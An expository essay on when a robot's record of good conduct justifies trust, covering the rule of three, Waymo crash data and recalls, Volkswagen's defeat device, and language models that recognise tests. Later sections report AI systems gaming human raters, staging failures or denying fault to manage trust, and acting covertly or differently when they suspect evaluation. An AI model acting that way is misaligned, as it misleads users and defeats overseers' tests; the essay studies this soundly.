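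Pagliarani and colleagues describe how a robot could use such estimates to decide when not to act. For each possible action it predicts a safety margin, such as

*ρ* = 1 − *F* / *F*<sub>max</sub>

where *F* is the force of contact with a person and *F*<sub>max</sub> the most that is acceptable for that person. The margin is positive while the force stays within the limit. Because the prediction is uncertain, the robot works with a pessimistic figure, one that the real margin should fall below in no more than, say, 5% of trials. If even that figure is positive, it goes ahead. Otherwise it uses a fallback, which for the drinks robot might mean leaving the cup on a side table. Scalds would need a margin of their own, since a gentle touch can still tip a cup.

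They present this as a proposal and have not measured whether it improves calibration. They also caution that the way a system presents its confidence changes how people use it. Refusals are harder to check than confidence reports because they have no outcome. If the robot won't carry tea over the sill, the woman never finds out whether it would have spilled. A robot that declines every difficult trip will have a spotless record that proves very little. A technician could put lukewarm water in the cup, override some of the refusals, and see whether the robot spills more often than on the trips it accepts.

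An honest refusal would also be better than the staged failures in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. In one calculation, the researchers assumed that their table-clearing robot would fail with the wine glass nine times in ten. If the person didn't step in at the start, the best plan was for the robot to fail on purpose with the bottles, so that she would take over before it reached for the glass. Saying that it couldn't hold the glass would have given her the same warning without misleading her about the bottles. Worse still, a robot that aimed only to maximize trust would reach for the glass first, partly because a person who doesn't yet trust it is likely to step in and so never see it fail.

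### Explanations and admissions

After stopping short of her chair, the robot might say, "I stopped because I saw your arm." This is evidence about how it decides only if a robot that had stopped for another reason would have said something else. If the robot plays the same sentence whenever it stops, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sentence gives no such evidence, however sensible it sounds. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* for robots that explain themselves using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The explanations can be clear and convincing but fail to reflect the robot's actual reasoning.

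Scripted speech can accompany a rise in trust too. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021), people laid a virtual table on a tablet with a robot that appeared to think aloud. For example, it could remind itself to be careful because knives are dangerous, although the knife was a picture. People trusted the robot more after the session than before. The researchers had designed a system that builds inner speech from what the robot perceives and remembers, but to give everyone the same experience, they simplified it so that each event on the tablet triggered a prewritten sentence. Because of the pandemic, they also could not recruit a comparison group, so the rise may have come just from spending time with the robot.

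The woman can test the robot's explanation against what it does next. If it stopped because of her arm, it should move on when she draws the arm back, stop again when she puts it out, and do the same after dark. A false explanation may pass one of these checks by luck but will probably fail another. Checking takes some effort. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations can have more effect on how much people trust a system than on how well calibrated that trust is.

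Robot makers have a reason to avoid admitting fault. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports that after a failed delivery, people whose trust was high were more likely to keep it if the robot denied responsibility than if it responded in any other way, probably because they blamed something else. A company that cared only about trust would therefore program its robot to deny responsibility for every failure. But if a robot always denies fault, people can't use its denials to tell whether it was at fault.

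An admission is most useful when the woman would otherwise have missed the fault, as many people did when Violette and colleagues' robot arm threw away a reusable flask. If the drinks robot reports that it has brought the wrong tablets, she should trust it less to bring the right tablets and more to report on itself. In the delivery study, a long explanation covering both the mistake and the steps taken to fix it showed some potential to repair trust, and Naderi and colleagues recommend combining a robot's apologies with corrective action. If the robot spills something while crossing the sill, she could ask to see it cross again.

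### Everyday norms and rare emergencies

In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that a robot should earn trust mainly through its everyday behaviour. Societies prosper through cooperation, which makes people vulnerable to one another, and social norms discourage them from exploiting that vulnerability. A robot built only to maximise its own reward would exploit people's vulnerability. Designers should therefore make robots follow the norms of the society they work in, and a robot earns trust by showing that it follows them consistently. A self-driving car does this by obeying traffic laws, signalling, taking turns and giving way.

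Kuipers thinks people worry too much about what he calls the Deadly Dilemma, in which a car must either hit a pedestrian or harm its passengers. Such dilemmas are extremely rare. Near misses, where a good driver can avoid both harms, are far more common, and a car can often prevent the dilemma by acting earlier. When a ball bounces out from between parked cars, a good driver slows down at once, because a child may be running after it.

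Most norm-following is like the easy deliveries. If the drinks robot waits at the door and keeps to one side of the hall, the woman can usefully predict its movements and knows where to walk. But a robot that would tip boiling tea over her if she fainted could behave the same way, so however often she sees this behavior, she learns almost nothing about what the robot would do if she fainted.

Kuipers's near misses are much better evidence, because a badly designed car probably wouldn't slow down for a ball before a child appeared. It might have a special rule for balls, though, so a car that also slows for a riderless scooter and an opening car door is more convincing than one that slows for ten balls.

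A robot's everyday conduct is better evidence of how it will act in an emergency if the same part of the robot handles both. Kuipers sketches a design in which a robot stores past situations along with what it did, what happened and whether that was good or bad, and handles a new situation by adapting what worked in the most similar ones. Ordinary experience would then shape its response to an emergency, though less reliably the less the emergency resembled anything in its memory. But if a separate circuit takes over in an emergency, the robot's everyday conduct is no evidence of how that circuit will behave. People assume that a human carer's courtesy and his response to a fall reflect the same character, but a robot's courtesy and its emergency stop may come from different suppliers.

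### A first session with the robot's limits

The woman could see some of these harder situations before she depends on the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", a structured set of first sessions in which users meet a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. They say people now mostly find these limits by chance, as drivers of partly automated cars do when the car fails during their first few drives. By then, users already have what they call "borrowed, not earned" trust, which comes from the robot's friendly looks and its maker's videos.

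Nobody appears to have tested such sessions yet, but the other proposals suggest what one might contain. The robot could carry lukewarm water in the cup across the rug and the sill, approach while the woman reaches for her glasses, and repeat the trip with the lamp off. She should also see it decline a task and fail at one. Mazzola and colleagues likewise expect first-hand experience to bring people's expectations closer to what a robot can do, though they warn that too much information can overwhelm people.

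At the end, somebody could ask her how many cups in ten she expects the robot to get over the sill, by day and by night, and compare her answers with its measured results. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest a similar check for a robot that hands cups of water to elderly hospital patients. Their check compares the contact forces patients expect with the forces the robot exerts. Patients who overestimate the risk can ask for a demonstration.

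The choice of situations matters as much as the results. Passing ten hard situations multiplies the odds that the robot is trustworthy by 600 only if an untrustworthy robot would fail about half of them. If the maker picks ten that even its worst robot can handle, passing them proves almost nothing. The woman or her daughter should choose some of them, preferably in parts of the house the maker has never seen.

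Even a well-chosen session goes out of date. The robot's software may change while she still thinks of it as it was on the first day, or its joints may wear while uneventful use makes her more confident. She could repeat the session after each update and watch the old and new software side by side, but she gets no such notice when the joints wear. Pagliarani and colleagues think the most important case is the person who has come to overtrust a robot after many routine handovers.

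## How much a record of good conduct proves

If the robot brings the woman in the chair four cups a day, it will have made about 300 deliveries after eleven weeks. If it hasn't spilled any of them, she may well stop watching it, which is sensible if she is only worried about small spills. But even a poor robot might scald her badly only once in several thousand trips, so eleven weeks without a spill are very weak evidence about the risk of a bad scald.

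### Rare harms

A short calculation shows what a clean record can rule out. Suppose the robot spills with the same probability *p* on every trip, and that the result of one trip doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* clean trips in a row is then

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would give the observed run a chance of less than 5%. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

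(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean deliveries the limit is 3/300, so the woman can conclude only that the robot spills on fewer than 1 trip in 100. It may be far better than that, but a robot that spilled once in a hundred trips would still have about a 5% chance of producing the same record. After her first forty cups, the limit was about 7%. (The Beta model gives nearly the same limits if she starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure.)

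A single spill raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. She would then need about 470 deliveries to bring the limit down to 1%, rather than 300 with no spills. The extra 170 tea deliveries would take about six weeks.

Showing that serious harm is rare enough takes a much longer record. If she thinks a bad scald is 10,000 times as bad as a cup of tea is good, depending on the robot is worthwhile only if it scalds her less than about once in 10,000 trips. She would need 30,000 deliveries without a scald, or about 20 years, to establish that from her own experience.

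A clean record is also weaker evidence if somebody has picked it from among many. If 10,000 households had robots that spilled on 1% of deliveries, about 490 of them would see no spills in their first 300 deliveries. The maker could fill its advertisements with sincere praise from those households.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives 275 million miles, all without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars did kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, demonstrating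 the difference would take about 5 billion miles.

### The longest robotaxi record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways, and it adjusts the human rates for the districts where its cars drive most. Its own analysis gives these results:

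| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The human rate for injury crashes includes an allowance for crashes that people don't report to the police. The other two human rates don't, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

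Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number to base a rate on, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is far below 58. That interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance.

The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers, and it does not report those crashes separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record without deaths.

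The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, has made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. At the time, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, but human drivers often didn't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted doubtful cases as crashes.

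On this count Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so the finding that Waymo crashed less overall is fairly secure. Findings about smaller categories are less secure. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure comes from two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo's newer figures, from over five times the distance, show 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

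Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. By the rule of three, this puts the rate below 6 per 100 million miles. The human drivers in their data had a rate of about 2.2. The record was therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times the human one.

The researchers also warn that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which is one reason fewer people got hurt. The analysis was independent, but the mileage data came from Waymo. No other company published enough mileage data for the researchers to calculate a rate.

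To judge how safe self-driving cars are, we need to know how far they have driven as well as how many accidents they have had. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because the company had put many more cars on the road, while the number per million miles was falling. Someone who knew only the count would have thought the cars were getting worse.

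### What the averages missed

Over the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the federal regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

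Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the cars returned to freeways in July. Between 1 October and 9 November, they entered closed freeway lanes eleven times. Three of these entries came after Waymo had tried to prevent them by restricting where the cars could drive, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. California then banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard".

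Waymo's crash table leaves out freeways, but even with freeways added it would not include any of the eleven entries, because none caused a collision or an injury. Whether an entry led to a crash depended partly on where the road workers happened to be standing.

A third fault did cause a crash. A police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it stopped. When passing traffic hid the officer from its sensors, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. One collision hardly changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles, but this one revealed a flaw that every car shared. The recalls for closed lanes and hand signals covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

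These faults don't refute the crash figures. A pedestrian in Phoenix still has good reason to think that a Waymo car is less likely to injure her than an average driver is. But a road worker behind a row of cones needs to know how the cars behave at cones, and the average contains very little information about that. An overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

overall rate = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

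where each *w* is the share of trips that take place in one kind of situation and each *r* is the failure rate in that situation. If *w* is tiny, *r* can be enormous without much effect on the total. Suppose one of the drinks robot's trips in every thousand takes place while a visiting toddler is in the hall, and that the robot always spills then. Its overall spill rate could still be only 0.1%, and it would have a 74% chance of completing 300 deliveries without a spill.

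### New tasks and unfamiliar homes

The woman may soon want the robot to do something it has never done for her, such as lifting a pan of soup off the stove. Her 300 cups are some evidence of how it would handle the soup, since both jobs need a steady grip, but they can't count in full.

*The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks* (2018), by Harold Soh and colleagues, models how people make this step. The models give a person's trust in a robot a separate value for each task. When the person sees the robot succeed at one task, their predicted trust rises for other tasks too, most of all for similar ones. A much simpler version multiplies each success by the similarity between the two tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If carrying tea has a similarity of 0.1 to lifting soup, 300 clean deliveries count as 30, and by the rule of three the risk of a dropped pan could still be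 as high as about 1 in 10.

It is hard to decide which tasks are similar. People judge similarity by how hard tasks are for people, but different tasks may be hard for a robot. A mug and a drinking glass seem almost the same to a person, but a robot whose depth camera works badly on transparent objects might carry the mug perfectly and crush the glass.

People seem to be selective about what they carry over from one task to another. Participants in the drone experiment by Xie and colleagues rated the drone's skill and risk-taking as it searched for targets. The skilled drone succeeded every time in clear weather and 66% of the time in thunderstorms. The unskilled one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. The mapping task that followed needed the same skill but involved no choice between safe and risky places, while firefighting involved the same kind of risk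 but needed a different skill.

On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the drone's skill differed by 0.14 on average between searching and mapping, and by 0.17 between searching and firefighting. Their ratings of its appetite for risk differed by 0.22 and 0.16. People therefore carried over their beliefs about skill more fully to mapping and their beliefs about risk more fully to firefighting, the tasks where each was relevant. The differences are small, though, and participants never saw how the drone did at the new tasks, so we can't tell from the experiment whether their conclusions would have helped them.

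Participants who preferred the risky option were more willing to hand over control to a drone that seemed to prefer it too, while cautious participants were less willing. A good record of bold choices may therefore give one person a reason to trust a robot and another a reason to keep control.

Participants had most trouble recognising the drone that was unskilled and cautious. At the end, 52.5% identified it correctly and 22.5% thought it was skilled and cautious. It usually picked the easier location, so it failed less often than its poor skill would suggest. Among participants who believed another person was controlling the drone, 25% identified it correctly and 52.5% thought it was skilled and cautious. A drinks robot that waits until the hall is empty could also seem skilled, and the woman might then ask it to carry soup through a room full of guests.

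A robot can fail in a new place as easily as at a new task. *Project Go-Big* describes how Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, is gathering training data on how people behave in a wide range of homes and workplaces. The company reports that its software learned to navigate cluttered spaces after training only on video of people.

Suppose a maker tested its robots in 30 homes that were new to them, and they completed every task. Tasks in one home aren't independent, because the same dark floor or narrow doorway may spoil all of them. If the worry is that some homes might have a feature that defeats the robot, the relevant sample size is the number of homes, not tasks. Success in all 30 would show only that fewer than about one home in ten has such a feature, however many tasks the robots completed in each.

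### Machine, fleet or software version

The woman's robot has its own worn joints but shares its software with thousands of others, so which record she should consult depends on what might go wrong. She needs her own machine's record to judge the risk of a loose tray, but the whole fleet's record is much better for a fault in how the software recognises arms, because it is much longer. If 10,000 households each receive four cups a day, the fleet makes 300,000 deliveries in about a week, while her robot alone would take more than 200 years to make that many.

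The fleet's record gives a precise average, but the robot's performance in a particular home may be very different. If 1% of homes have a door sill that makes the robot stumble and spill on every trip, the fleet will spill on about 1% of its trips, while nearly every owner sees no spills. An owner with such a sill learns more from her first day with the robot than from the fleet's record.

The record also has to come from the software that is running now. In most of its safety research, Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because dividing them would leave too few for reliable statistics. Its mileage has grown quickly, so recent miles make up a larger share of the total. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how the company's cars have affected safety. Waymo uses a separate process of tests and approvals to decide whether a new release is safe, and treats the crash record as a later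 check on that process.

When a long record is used to judge a new release, it is evidence about how well the company tests its software, and only indirectly about the release itself. The rule of three applies here too, with *n* as the number of updates. If a company has sent out 20 updates and none has made its robots worse, the chance that the next one will could still be as high as 14%, even if the robots made a million deliveries without incident between updates.

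Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human one, which is consistent with earlier studies of the same programme. They take this as a sign that the company has kept its level of safety while its technology and territory changed, which gives some reassurance about its updates. But the school bus and freeway cases show that an announced correction may not work. So after a correction, the woman needs to see the robot handle the situation it used to get wrong.

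Makers may be tempted to use updates to dismiss a robot's failures while still counting its successes. After a series of spills at the kitchen sill, the company might tell the woman that they no longer count because the robot has new software. But if the new software changes how the robot moves, her record of clean deliveries is out of date too. If it changes only how the robot crosses sills, she can keep her evidence about the rug and discard all her evidence about the sill, good and bad. To do this, she needs to know what the update changed, so release notes that list only "bug fixes and improvements" are not enough.

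A robot that keeps learning in her home is even harder to assess, because it may change a little after every trip. It might learn to handle her hallway better than any factory version could, but software that learns something new can get worse at what it did before. Its behaviour may also gradually diverge from the rest of the fleet's, making other households' experience less relevant to hers. A maker could limit the problem by letting the robot learn where the furniture is while keeping its rules for stopping near people fixed, so that the record of those rules would remain valid.

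### Help from a distance

Some robots have a good record partly because people help them. A remote operator may steer the machine or only answer its questions. Waymo says its cars can contact a human agent for more information in unusual or difficult situations, and that this is one reason it has been able to expand safely. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal crash data don't distinguish between these two kinds of help.

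Suppose the drinks robot asks its operators for help on 2% of its trips. It would spill on half of those trips without help, but the operators always prevent the spill, and it never spills on its other trips. Its record is then perfect, though without the operators it would spill on 1 trip in 100. The record is accurate for the robot and its operators together, and the woman can rely on it for as long as she has both. But the company might cut the number of operators to save money, or her internet connection might fail while the robot is carrying a drink.

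Someone watching a robot may not be able to tell whether a person is helping it. The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes* describes a film of a Figure robot doing housework and quotes the company's chief executive as claiming that "nothing in this film is teleoperated", meaning that nobody steered the robot from elsewhere. He may be right, but viewers have to take his word for it. The people who bet on Violette and colleagues' robot arm didn't know that an operator was controlling it.

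The record would be more useful if the maker logged every request for help and what the robot was about to do when it asked. Engineers could then replay those trips in simulation to estimate how often the robot would have failed alone. If the robot asks for help less often and spills stay equally rare, the robot itself is probably improving, unless the maker has made it less willing to ask.

### When a record warrants trust

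A record justifies trusting the robot on its next trip only if it is long enough for the harm in question, includes the failures, and comes from similar trips by effectively the same robot with the same help. The woman's own record and the maker's log meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Her own 300 cups | A maker's log of a million deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Long enough for the harm | Enough for frequent spills, far too short for serious scalds | With no serious scalds, limits the average rate to about 3 in a million |
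| Includes the failures | She sees spills but may miss a near miss behind her chair | Depends on what the maker counts, and on whether owners report burns |
| Similar trips | Her own rooms, mostly by day | Many homes and hours, but perhaps no sill like hers |
| The same robot | Her own machine, until the next update | Many machines, and perhaps many versions |
| The same help | She may not know about any operator | The maker knows and can say |

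The two records partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If the log lists no serious scalds under the present software, and the robot has managed her rug and doorways when bringing her own cups, she has fairly good grounds for leaving her arm on the armrest during the day. She may not learn much from either record about a night-time trip over an unusual sill. For that she needs a demonstration, or outside tests that give her a better starting estimate than her own guess.

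She also has to keep the record up to date. If the tray works loose in the twelfth week, her trust is warranted only if something would make her notice, such as a tea towel under the cup that she checks for drips.

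## When good conduct under observation is misleading

The woman in the chair was in the room for all 300 of the robot's clean deliveries to her. She can use them to predict what it will do at other times only if it behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Unlike a kettle, software can react to signs that a person is present or that a test is under way, and some does so even though no one designed it to.

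She would notice a spill on her lap, so the question matters most for things she can't see from her chair, such as whether the robot rinses her cup properly or switches off its camera in her bedroom. It also matters for anything a laboratory has tested on her behalf.

### Why imitation defeats a record

Suppose that whenever somebody is watching, an untrustworthy robot does exactly what a trustworthy one would do. Everything the woman sees then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no amount of watching changes her odds that the robot is trustworthy.

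A long record can still rule out robots that are openly clumsy. Suppose a user initially thinks her robot is 90% likely to be steady, 9% likely to be clumsy and 1% likely to be an imitator. After enough clean deliveries, the probability that it is clumsy becomes negligible, and the probability that it is steady rises to 0.90/0.91, or 98.9%. Another million clean deliveries would not raise it further, because an imitator would make them too.

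Most imitators would make mistakes. Suppose an untrustworthy robot detects 95% of the time that she is watching, and then does as well as a trustworthy one. In the hard situations described earlier, a trustworthy robot succeeded 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 50%, so this imitator would succeed 93% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5). Ten successes in a row would multiply her odds that the robot is trustworthy by 1.3, rather than by the 600 she would get without imitation. She would need about 270 successes in a row to multiply her odds by 600.

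Human strangers can cause the same problem. A swindler borrows ten pounds and repays it on time, does the same with fifty, and disappears with five thousand. He repays as long as he expects to gain more from being trusted later than from keeping the money now. An honest borrower repays too, so a lender can't use small loans to tell the two apart, though he can use them to find out who is careless or broke. If a new carer always brings back the right change from the shops, the woman has learned little about what he would do with her bank card.

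The swindler is waiting for a bigger prize, whereas the machines in the cases below responded to signs of a test. He also has to keep up his act and may slip when tired or drunk, while software can behave differently under test for years without a slip. But although nobody can copy the carer and leave the copy alone with a bank card to see what happens, engineers can do something close to that with a robot's software.

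### Easy conditions and pleasing conduct

Conduct can differ between tests and use without any imitation, because people tend to watch in easy conditions. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) covers robots that navigate by following instructions in ordinary language. One method succeeded 61% of the time in simulation but only 22% of the time on a real robot, while a method with a different structure succeeded 51% of the time on the real robot. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), which describes another navigation system, reports three kinds of failure that had never appeared in simulation, including one caused by drifting light.

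Performance doesn't always differ between simulation and the real world. *ENACT* (2025) reports no significant difference in how well AI models answered questions about simulated and real pictures from a robot's viewpoint, although answering questions is easier than crossing a room. Where performance does differ, the robot isn't hiding anything, and harder tests would reveal the difference.

Training can also teach a robot to appear to do a task without doing it. Developers often reward a system for behaviour that human raters approve of, and raters can judge only what they see. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it from video. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The robot had learned what earned approval, and it didn't need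 to detect that anyone was watching to do so.

A drinks robot that learned from raters' videos might likewise wipe only the part of the tray that faced the camera. More videos from the same angle would reinforce the habit. In the 2017 case, the researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case of a machine that could distinguish a test from ordinary use. American regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car followed a set pattern of speeds with its wheels on rollers. The main city test took 31 minutes and covered 11 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that regulators publish these conditions so that any independent party can repeat the test fairly, and that manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a test looks like.

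The engine software used measurements such as time and distance travelled to detect the standard pattern. It ran the pollution controls fully when it found a match and cut them back otherwise. In a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its supervisors had realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the new nitrogen oxide limits and attract enough buyers. When engineers objected in 2006, a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

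Researchers at West Virginia University later drove three diesel cars on the road with portable measuring equipment, and two of the cars also went through the laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the work. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* gives these results for nitrogen oxides:

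| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km, under the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km, under the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on hilly rural roads |

A gap like this doesn't prove that a car recognises tests. The third car shows how much hills can matter, and one of the researchers said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that road emissions three or four times the laboratory level wouldn't have surprised him. The team also ran a car on rollers through a close simulation of its road route, using the same instruments, which made it harder to blame the route or the equipment. California's regulator then ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific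 questions, while the company offered other explanations and supposed fixes for more than a year.

Volkswagen's software misled the certifiers first. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to certify any car with a "defeat device", software or hardware that weakens the pollution controls in normal driving without a permitted reason. It certified these cars based on their test results and Volkswagen's statements. The measurements were correct, since the cars did emit very little on the test rollers, but they didn't indicate what the cars emitted on the road.

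Owners couldn't detect the certifiers' mistake either, because a driver can't see how much nitrogen oxide her car emits, however long she has driven it. The label under the bonnet repeated the mistake. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the American settlements covered about 590,000 cars.

Volkswagen also used software updates to improve the deception. In 2012, parts were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and wearing out their exhaust systems. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. The company installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told customers it was an improvement. An owner who trusts a robot's release notes could be misled in the same way.

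### Language models that recognise tests

People at Volkswagen deliberately wrote the code that recognised a test, but large language models can often recognise tests without being programmed to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript and used the answers to score how much the transcript resembled a test.

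They measured success as the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best in its family. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Its best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out tasks.

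These figures measure what models can do when asked. The question itself may suggest a test, and a model that can recognise a test may never consider whether it is in one while it works. Li and colleagues also found that models judged partly by writing style, since the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in the scores.

There is evidence that models mention being tested without being asked about it. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of runs in one set of 2025 tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that the model often identified a test's exact purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the rate of remarks about being tested by a later model,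 Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Models that don't write out their reasoning made such remarks less than 1% of the time, but they may have recognised the tests without saying so.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's models not to act covertly, and the models then acted covertly much less often. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and recognising a test made them less likely to act covertly. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising tests. More generally, some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging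 Risks* (2026).

Models do not always recognize when they are being tested, so a model that behaved well only when it thought it was being tested would sometimes misbehave during a test. Its good conduct in tests would still be weak evidence of how it behaves unobserved, and would become weaker as it got better at recognizing tests.

### How far this applies to robots

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that most robots in use are still single-purpose industrial machines, though general-purpose AI models are beginning to run robots. The most direct evidence about such robots comes from simulation. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven tasks, each with a danger the instruction didn't mention. In one, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. The models faced the same tasks in several forms,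 from a question in a chat to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm.

In early versions, models that faced the danger immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks first. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the model still seemed to suspect a test in 19% of those where it gave a single answer and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the rest.

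Suspicion may not have caused that difference. Models were more suspicious and acted more safely when they gave single answers, so the form of the task could explain part of it. Suspicion also didn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, the model reasoned that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas.

A larger difference, unrelated to suspicion, was between answering a question in a chat and controlling the simulated arm step by step. Models chose the dangerous action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes in which they controlled the arm. Three models that anyone can download and run accounted for the increase. Models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 chat episodes and 69 of 120 episodes with the arm. A maker that tested its robot's software by asking what it would do could have badly misjudged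 its conduct, even if no one hid anything.

There is some evidence that models running a simulated robot occasionally suspect they are being tested, and weak evidence that they then act more safely. Nobody appears to have shown this with a physical robot. That the woman's robot might behave better for an inspector is inferred from cars that people programmed to cheat and from language models working mostly with text. A certifier could reasonably check for this, but the woman does not yet have reason to assume it.

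### Looking without warning

The obvious response is to observe the robot when it can't tell it's being watched. This worked with Volkswagen because the software couldn't distinguish the researchers' trips from ordinary driving. The woman's daughter could put a harmless dye inside a cup to see whether the robot washes it out, or attach a meter to the internet router to record when the robot sends data from the bedroom.

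If the robot can't detect these checks, an imitator has no cue to behave well, and the likelihood ratio rises above 1 again. But only undetected checks count, so if the robot passes 20 of them, then by the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, however many deliveries the woman has watched openly. Robots also carry many sensors, so a check that goes unnoticed now may be detected after an update.

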